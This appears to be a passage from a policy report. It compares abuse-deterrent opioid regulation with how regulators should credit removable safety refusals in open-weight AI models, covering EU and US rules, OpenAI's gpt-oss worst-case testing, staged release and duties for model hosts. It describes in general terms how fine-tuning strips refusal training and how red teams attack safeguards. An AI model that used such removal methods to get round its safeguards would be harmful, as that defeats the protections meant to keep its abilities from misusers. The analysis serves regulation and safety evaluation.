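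Using an economic model, ICER estimated that switching patients to deterrent opioids would cost about $1.4 billion for each additional overdose death prevented. It also estimated that if Massachusetts moved everyone taking prescription opioids to deterrent versions, drug spending would rise by $475 million a year, while costs related to abuse would fall by $21 million.

About 65% of the state's 173,000 opioid users were taking versions without a deterrent, so roughly 112,000 people would have to switch. Each person who switched would add about $4,200 in drug costs and save about $190 in abuse-related costs. The extra drug cost would have to fall by about 96% for the policy to pay for itself, not counting the value of preventing suffering and death.

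Other estimates differ widely. *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation* cites one forecast that deterrent opioids would raise US healthcare costs by $533 million, and another that they could save $429 million a year in medical costs. It also cites possible savings of $4.3 billion in Canada, which is ten times the US savings estimate even though Canada has about a ninth as many people. The forecasts must rest on very different assumptions.

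Displacement could change the result more than any of these prices. If a heroin death replaced each death that deterrent tablets prevented, as Evans and colleagues concluded for OxyContin, the policy would not reduce total deaths at any price.

### Canada's decision not to require deterrence

Canada considered requiring deterrence by law. In 2012, Purdue replaced OxyContin there with OxyNEO, a crush-resistant tablet, but the patent on the original was expiring and six other companies began making generics without a deterrent. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) traces the debate that followed through parliamentary records.

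Two Canadian parliamentary committees heard evidence in 2013 and 2014. Nine witnesses told the House of Commons health committee that they supported deterrent designs, five were sceptical and four had mixed views. The committee recommended only that Health Canada, the national drug regulator, consider the merits of these designs. A Senate committee recommended making deterrence a condition of approval for every prescription opioid with the potential for abuse.

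Health Canada proposed regulations in 2015, but the new Liberal government abandoned them in 2016. Kevin Sorenson, a Conservative member of Parliament, then tried to revive the idea with Bill C-307. Parliament debated the bill from September 2016 to April 2017, but it failed.

Supporters argued that deterrent pills would protect patients and make opioids less useful to people who crushed, injected or illegally sold them. A representative of Canada's pharmacists said stocking crushable generics made pharmacies more vulnerable to robbery. The head of the Assembly of First Nations worried that the new generics would worsen addiction in Indigenous communities. This was partly an argument for reducing the supply of oxycodone, since a deterrent tablet is as addictive as a crushable one when taken as directed.

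Opponents doubted that the designs would reduce total harm, because users could defeat them or switch drugs. Most Canadian opioid deaths didn't involve snorting or injecting pills. Some opponents also wanted to keep existing prescription opioids available as a safer supply for people already addicted. The generic manufacturers argued that their products were cheaper and that, unlike Purdue, they didn't promote opioids to doctors. They had a commercial interest in defeating the proposal, which Purdue stood to profit from.

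Purdue's history made its evidence harder to trust. Nav Persaud, a professor of family medicine at the University of Toronto, pointed out that the company had once falsely claimed that the original OxyContin was less prone to abuse. He expected the new claim to cause the same problem.

Health Canada raised a narrower legal objection. Its officials said that they had to assess a drug's risks to its intended patients, and that US regulators had more freedom to consider abuse by other people. The FDA counted OxyContin's potential for abuse as part of its safety. This helps explain why the two countries treated the same old tablet so differently, even though neither had strong evidence that replacing it would reduce overdoses.

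Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues criticize how supporters described the crisis, arguing that the focus on tampering drew attention away from overprescribing and addiction among patients. One researcher also did all the coding of the speeches. Their account is more reliable as a record of the arguments than as a test of which side was right.

### False assurance

A deterrence claim can cause harm by giving people false assurance. Doctors might prescribe an opioid more freely or watch patients less closely because they wrongly think a crush-resistant tablet is less addictive.

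Nearly half of 320 US prescribers surveyed wrongly believed that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive than other opioids or had been proven to reduce abuse by swallowing. Only a third knew that they were just as addictive. The respondents included physicians, physician assistants, nurse practitioners and dentists, and all had prescribed opioids to at least five people in the previous month. The results appeared at the end of an 888-page FDA briefing document for the 2020 meeting, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021).

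An earlier survey of 1,000 primary care doctors similarly found that almost half thought deterrent pills were less addictive than ordinary opioids, according to HealthDay's *Many Doctors Underestimate Risks of Prescription Painkillers* (2015). The study's leader, Caleb Alexander, told Pharmacy Times that clinicians "may be falsely assured".

Purdue's promotion in Canada could have encouraged this mistake. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues describe brochures that called OxyNEO "far safer", with an asterisk leading to a small-print note that the clinical significance of the results was not yet established. In 2014, Purdue ran eight advertisements in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that presented OxyNEO as a recommended first choice for severe pain. The company also promoted the drug from a prominent booth at a conference for pain specialists.

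The term "abuse-deterrent" may be part of the problem. In comments to the FDA, the National Center for Health Research suggested calling a pill "crush-resistant" if it resists crushing, since many people take "abuse-deterrent" to mean less addictive. The FDA's *Health Care Providers' Understanding of Opioid Analgesic Abuse Deterrent Formulations* (2020) describes a planned experiment in which about 1,000 health professionals would read descriptions using one of four terms, then answer questions testing what they understood and asking what they intended to do.

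Even a modest increase in prescribing could cancel a safeguard's benefit. Suppose that a deterrent reduces the harm from each prescription by a share *p*, and false assurance increases the number of prescriptions by a share *g*. Compared with the original level, total harm is then

*(1 − p) × (1 + g)*

If the safeguard prevents 10% of the harm from each prescription, an 11% increase in prescriptions is enough to cancel the benefit.

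The evidence that this happened is weak. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids: A Survey of Physician Beliefs, Behaviors, and Psychology* (Dasgupta, Brown and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 374 Kentucky physicians. Only a third considered whether an opioid had an abuse deterrent when prescribing. Among those who prescribed OxyContin, 4% said they chose it mainly for its deterrent, while 33% said another prescriber had already started the patient on it. A quarter of the physicians had decided against prescribing abuse-deterrent opioids because patients might switch to heroin.

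These answers suggest that false assurance wasn't a major cause of OxyContin prescriptions in Kentucky in 2019. But only 9% of the physicians who received the survey responded, and people don't always know why they made a decision. The survey also can't show what persuaded the doctors who first put those patients on OxyContin.

Opioid prescribing didn't surge nationally either. It fell after 2012, even as the FDA approved more abuse-deterrent products. Doctors may still have given some patients higher doses or monitored them less closely because of a deterrence label. Researchers could test this by correcting the misunderstanding among a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their later prescribing and monitoring with other doctors'.

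## How much credit AI regulators should give a safeguard that can be removed

After the FDA approved a deterrent tablet, it could wait for more studies, change the label if the results were disappointing, and ask the maker to stop selling the drug. A regulator judging an open-weight model has less room for error, because a release is permanent. Before the release, the regulator has to decide how much the model's removable refusals should lower its estimate of the risk.

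### Full credit, no credit and graded credit

Let *H* be the extra harm people would do with the model if it refused nothing, beyond what they could already do with search engines and existing models. The regulator's estimate is then

*estimated extra harm = H × (1 − credit)*

where credit is a number from 0 to 1. Under a full-credit rule, the regulator judges the model as released, so a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in tests gets a credit of 0.9. Under a no-credit rule, the regulator judges the model as if someone had already stripped it, and the credit is 0. Under a graded rule, the credit depends on the kind of harm, the people likely to attempt it and the measured cost of removing the safeguard.

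These rules determine how the regulator estimates risk, not how much risk it accepts. A regulator that gives a safeguard no credit may still approve a model if the model without that safeguard would add little to what people can already do.

The best argument for full credit is that most people run a model as the developer supplied it. A regulator who approves a car doesn't assume the buyer will disconnect the brakes. Refusal tests are also inexpensive and easy to repeat. And since people can sometimes get around refusals in closed models by prompting, ignoring refusals only in open models could hold open models to a stricter standard. The trade association SIIA (2024) raised a similar concern about fairness when it urged US officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available. But a regulator can measure marginal risk as easily with a model's safeguards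 removed as with them in place, so SIIA's position doesn't commit it to full credit.

Few people defend giving removable safeguards full credit as a rule, but common practice comes close to it. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of how the model behaves after tampering. The main weakness of full credit is that two models with the same refusal rate get the same credit, even if one model's safeguards take minutes to remove and the other's take months.

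The case for graded credit is that the same safeguard may stop most casual misusers but almost no organised ones. A graded rule would also reward developers for making safeguards harder to remove. Giving full credit regardless of removal, or no credit on the assumption that the safeguard will be removed, would not create that incentive. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. In a comment on draft US guidelines, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for advice on methods that stop fine-tuning from easily undoing a model's safeguards. That request makes most sense if safeguards that are harder to remove should count for more.

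Graded credit requires evidence that regulators mostly don't have. The US agency NTIA acknowledged in *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report, that it had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. The rule also leaves much to the regulator's judgement, and similar flexibility at the FDA left drug makers unsure what result would be good enough.

### The argument for giving no credit

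The argument for no credit has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. Removing the safeguard is cheap, and stripped copies spread.
3. The people who could cause the worst harm will remove the safeguard or find a copy without it.
4. Credit encourages developers to publish models they would otherwise hold back.

If all four are true, letting a removable safeguard count in a model's favour seems reckless. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the pilot counter-terrorism benchmark, came close to this position in July 2026. It suggested that if a highly capable model's safeguards prove removable, the right response may be to control the model's release or not to release it at all.

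The first premise is nearly certain, but a safeguard that prevents harm for a year before stripped copies become common still has value. The extra harm a model can do also tends to shrink as newer open models overtake it, so the early period may matter most. Because a release is permanent, a regulator has good reason to leave a wide margin for error, but that needn't reduce the credit to zero.

The second premise is well supported for refusal training, which Hossain and colleagues overcame in all 21 models they tested. It is weaker for filtered training data, which withstood far more retraining. A no-credit rule can allow for this difference, because filtering lowers *H* and so benefits the developer without any credit. But if the regulator assumes that removal works, a developer who finds a lasting way to protect refusals gets nothing for it. Under a better version of the rule, testers would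 try to remove the model's safeguards and then judge the resulting model.

The third premise is most convincing for biological weapons. A refusal is unlikely to stop someone who can obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and keep it secret, when that person can download a copy of the model with the safeguard removed. A few capable people might never look for such a copy, but a regulator would be unwise to count on that.

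However, the conclusion extends this premise about the worst harms to all harms. Casual or impulsive people cause much of the ordinary harm, and many use whatever tool is at hand, as the requests for sexualised images that AI Forensics monitored suggest. A refusal could plausibly stop some of them, though there is little direct evidence of how many. Under a no-credit rule, a model that refuses to write threats to someone's former partner gets the same score as one that writes them. That is hard to justify unless nearly everyone who wants such threats would seek out a model with its safeguards removed.

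There is little evidence for the fourth premise. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may add superficial safeguards just to do well in evaluations. But developers already publish powerful models, although no regulator has offered them much credit for safeguards. Özcan and colleagues list several other motives for publishing, including attracting outside users, increasing demand for a company's other products, and a belief that public scrutiny finds more flaws than internal testing. Credit would probably affect developers' decisions mainly where the law made release depend on it. In those cases, giving credit could encourage developers to publish riskier models, but refusing all credit could discourage them from improving their safeguards.

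The four premises strongly support giving refusals no credit against harms that depend on skilled or organised people, but they don't justify the same rule for harassment.

### What current rules say about removal

Of the main European and American rules, only the EU's code of practice clearly commits developers to testing their safeguards against removal:

| Rule | Legal force | Tests against removal |
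|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, to the extent that the developer relies on the safeguards |
| US guidelines on misuse risk (2025 draft) | Voluntary | Recommended for consideration |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No apparent requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | No apparent requirement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | No apparent requirement |

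The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The relevant part of the code is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

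The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer will release the model. Refusal training alone could hardly meet that standard in a model with published weights, at least for serious harms. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to show that a model is acceptably safe, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case people get around the safeguard or switch it off.

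Developers can't avoid these duties by assessing only the version that refuses harmful requests, because the code generally defines a "model" to include versions with few safeguards or none. The developer's report to the AI Office must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which may involve fine-tuning. This is a form of graded credit. Like the FDA's guidance, though, the code sets no minimum for how hard a safeguard must be to remove.

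One of the code's remedies, withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks become unacceptable, is poorly suited to open weights. The code's suggestion to keep the weights private at first is more realistic.

The main US guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of the standards agency NIST that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It recommends testing safeguards by having a red team, a group playing the role of attackers, try to defeat them. It advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. It also advises them to consider testing the model without safeguards. If the red team has less time or money than a real attacker would, the developer can compensate by making the team's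 task easier.

Under the institute's definition, a model with dangerous abilities is potentially dangerous, and so subject to assessment, even if the developer has added safeguards to keep users from reaching those abilities. The developer can give the safeguards credit later, when estimating the remaining risk, but only after tests have shown that they work. The recommendations are voluntary, and the institute presents them as examples that may not suit every case.

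The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report serious incidents. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach very light-touch. None of the four is a duty to test whether people can remove a model's safeguards.

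SB 53 could still encourage such tests indirectly. According to the legislative summary published by CalMatters, a large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If those standards came to include removal tests, developers would have to explain how they dealt with that part of the standards. They could presumably say they had decided against testing, since this requirement is only to describe their approach.

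Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states requires them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that auditors will check compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. If a developer's framework doesn't include removal tests, an auditor may have no reason to ask for them. Developers below the revenue threshold won't need an audit, however capable the models they give away.

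China's rules matter too, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules for generative AI applied to both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

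OpenAI has come closest to applying a no-credit rule to its own model. In July 2025 it delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. It released the model only after judging that even a version retrained for malicious tasks added no substantial danger, so the decision didn't depend on gpt-oss continuing to refuse harmful requests.

Özcan and colleagues point out that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared. This doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion, since the company had already considered what someone could do by retraining the model. Their more serious criticisms are that OpenAI used its own framework and that no outside body oversaw the decision.

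In a paper published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Four months later, Tech Against Terrorism said it knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards. The two statements conflict if training a model to do harm counts as an attempt to remove its safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism may have meant something narrower, since it wanted developers to report how well their safeguards resist removal, while OpenAI's test mainly measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

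For biological weapons, OpenAI's question is more important. If even a retrained model adds little danger, it hardly matters how long the retraining took. For harassment, almost any capable model can do the damage, so a regulator would learn more from measuring how many people the refusals deter. The claim that no developer has published a removal test is too strong if it includes worst-case tests, but developers seem to have published very little about how much effort it takes to remove their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism estimates that a competent team could measure this for a leading model in a few weeks, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

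### Releasing a model in stages

A regulator that is unsure about a safeguard can put off approving or blocking a full release while the developer widens access in stages. The developer can first offer the model through its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, then give the weights to selected users, and publish them only if the earlier stages go well. Both the EU code and the US draft include some form of staged release.

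Letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers could be especially informative. The developer could learn how often customers try to remove refusals and what they do afterwards, while still being able to end their access. Casper and colleagues note that a developer running such a trial would usually not restrict the training data, because the purpose is to see realistic misuse.

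Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models have to meet stricter conditions before release. In high-stakes fields, some weights might be given only to verified users with approved purposes. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and testing methods, rather than each company setting its own.

Staged release has limits. Someone planning a serious attack can wait for the public release, so a trial without incidents doesn't prove the model is safe. Once verified users have the weights, a single leak can make them public. Licence terms offer little protection either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

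Developers could also run part of the model on their own servers while most of it runs on the user's machine. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. Developers could instead publish the weights in encrypted form, but existing methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model has more than 100 billion.

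### Duties for hosts and inference providers

Developers have little influence over how easily people can find and run a model whose safeguards have been removed. Websites that host models for download, such as Hugging Face, have more, as do inference providers, which run models on their own computers for paying customers. State laws have so far focused less on these companies than on developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 focuses on the development of advanced models, unlike laws that also regulate how businesses use AI systems.

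The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that hosts adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and that they monitor for violations and report evidence of harm. It also recommends that developers work with hosts to deal with versions of a model distributed to increase misuse. Tech Against Terrorism wants inference providers to have duties too, including proportionate checks on customers who run models without their safeguards at scale.

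Duties on hosts would mainly affect small models, which people can download and run at home. If websites stopped recommending versions stripped of safeguards or offering them by default, casual users would have to work harder to find one. Duties on inference providers would have more effect on the largest models, which few people can run on their own machines. An inference provider can also see what its customers ask, so it could restore some of the monitoring that developers lose when they publish weights.

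Enforcement would be difficult. Casper and colleagues say that hosts already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Researchers have developed ways to tell from the weights alone which model another was built from, which could help hosts find stripped copies under new names. But people can move to another website, as they did after Civitai banned models that imitate real people. A complete ban would also obstruct security researchers and others with good reasons to use stripped models. Hosts could instead ask for verification before allowing downloads of the most capable stripped models, and keep the rest available but less prominent.

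### Four categories of evidence for AI models

A regulator that gives graded credit needs to know which evidence to ask for. The FDA's four categories of studies can be adapted to open-weight models. The adaptation below is this report's own, and no regulator appears to have adopted it.

**Category 1** tests measure how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards. An independent team tries to remove them, starting with simple methods and moving to harder ones until it succeeds, and records the money, time and skill required. It also checks whether harmless fine-tuning weakens the refusals by accident, as drug makers test what happens when a patient cuts a tablet. The regulator compares the results with those for other open models, as the FDA compares one tablet with others.

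For **Category 2, the ability that survives**, the team measures how well the stripped model performs dangerous tasks, including when it has documents and a search tool. The team then trains the model further for harmful use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the resulting model adds almost nothing to what people can already do, the regulator can skip Category 3 for that kind of harm.

**Category 3: help that realistic misusers obtain.** Volunteers with different levels of skill attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in a crime or an attack. The regulator can adapt the FDA's formula for drug liking:

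*reduction in help = (S − R) ÷ (S − B) × 100%*

*S* is the average score of volunteers who receive the stripped model, *R* the score of those who receive the released model, and *B* the score of those who have only search and existing models. If *S* is 70, *R* is 40 and *B* is 30, the safeguard removed 30 of the 40 points the model would have added, or 75%.

The result depends on what the volunteers are allowed to do. If those with the released model may also look for a stripped copy, and enough of them find one to raise *R* to 60, the reduction falls to 25%. Allowing this search makes the test more realistic and lets it measure some displacement, which the FDA's drug-liking trials can't. But criminals may be more persistent than volunteers, so the regulator should treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

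Category 4 evidence is misuse observed after release. Researchers count copies of the model with the safeguard removed, follow forum discussions, collect incident reports and ask inference providers what they see. The EU code already suggests several of these methods. They reveal little about people who run models privately, and the results come too late to change the release. A regulator can use the results to decide how much credit to give the developer's next model, or to tighten hosts' duties.

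Regulators should give credit only for reducing a named kind of harm, just as the FDA's labels name the routes of abuse that a tablet is expected to deter. A developer might be able to say that a model's refusals are expected to reduce casual harassment, but not to stop anyone willing to download a copy with the refusals removed. A general claim that the model is "safeguarded" could falsely reassure people, as the term "abuse-deterrent" did with doctors.

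### One model under the three rules

Consider an invented open-weight model that refuses 90% of harmful requests. The regulator accepts up to 50 units of extra harm of each kind. For graded credit, it estimates how much of the harm would come from people who keep using the released version, and assumes that refusals prevent 90% of that part:

*credit = 0.9 × share of harm from people who keep the released version*

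| Kind of harm | Extra harm if stripped (*H*) | Share from people who keep the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 100 | 80% |
| Fraud | 40 | 20% |
| Biological weapons | 200 | 5% |

Harassment has a high *H* because the model is popular and reaches many people who would never have looked for another one. Those people are also unlikely to look for a copy with the safeguard removed. Fraud has a low *H* because organised fraudsters already have models that are nearly as good. The figure for biological weapons combines a small probability with a very large number of deaths.

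The three rules give these estimates and verdicts:

| Kind of harm | Full credit | No credit | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10, acceptable | 100, too high | 28, acceptable |
| Fraud | 4, acceptable | 40, acceptable | 33, acceptable |
| Biological weapons | 20, acceptable | 200, too high | 191, too high |

The risk of fraud is acceptable under all three rules, because even a model with its safeguards removed adds little to it. Graded credit leads to the same decision as full credit for harassment and the same decision as no credit for biological weapons.

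The developer can't publish the model for one purpose and withhold it for another, so a single unacceptable risk blocks the release. The full-credit rule allows the release, while the no-credit and graded rules block it. Suppose the developer then retrains the model without hazardous biological material, and testers who remove its safeguards and try to restore the knowledge can get only 30 units of extra harm from it. The graded rule now allows the release. The no-credit rule still blocks it because of harassment, and the public loses all the model's other uses. The full-credit rule would have given the developer no regulatory reason to filter the data.

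Under the graded rule, the regulator would allow the release in the harassment case only if at least 56% of the harm would come from people who keep the released version, and that share is uncertain. If a popular app began offering a copy without the safeguard by default and the share fell to 40%, the extra harm would be 64 units, and the regulator couldn't reverse its decision. A cautious regulator might allow for this by halving the credit in advance, but that would also raise the estimated extra harm to 64 units and block the release. When the evidence is weak, a graded rule can therefore be as strict as a rule that gives no credit.

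Better evidence would matter less for biological weapons. Before the developer filters the training data, the graded rule would accept that risk only if at least 83% of the harm came from people who used the model without removing its safeguards, and nobody has a good reason to expect a share that high.
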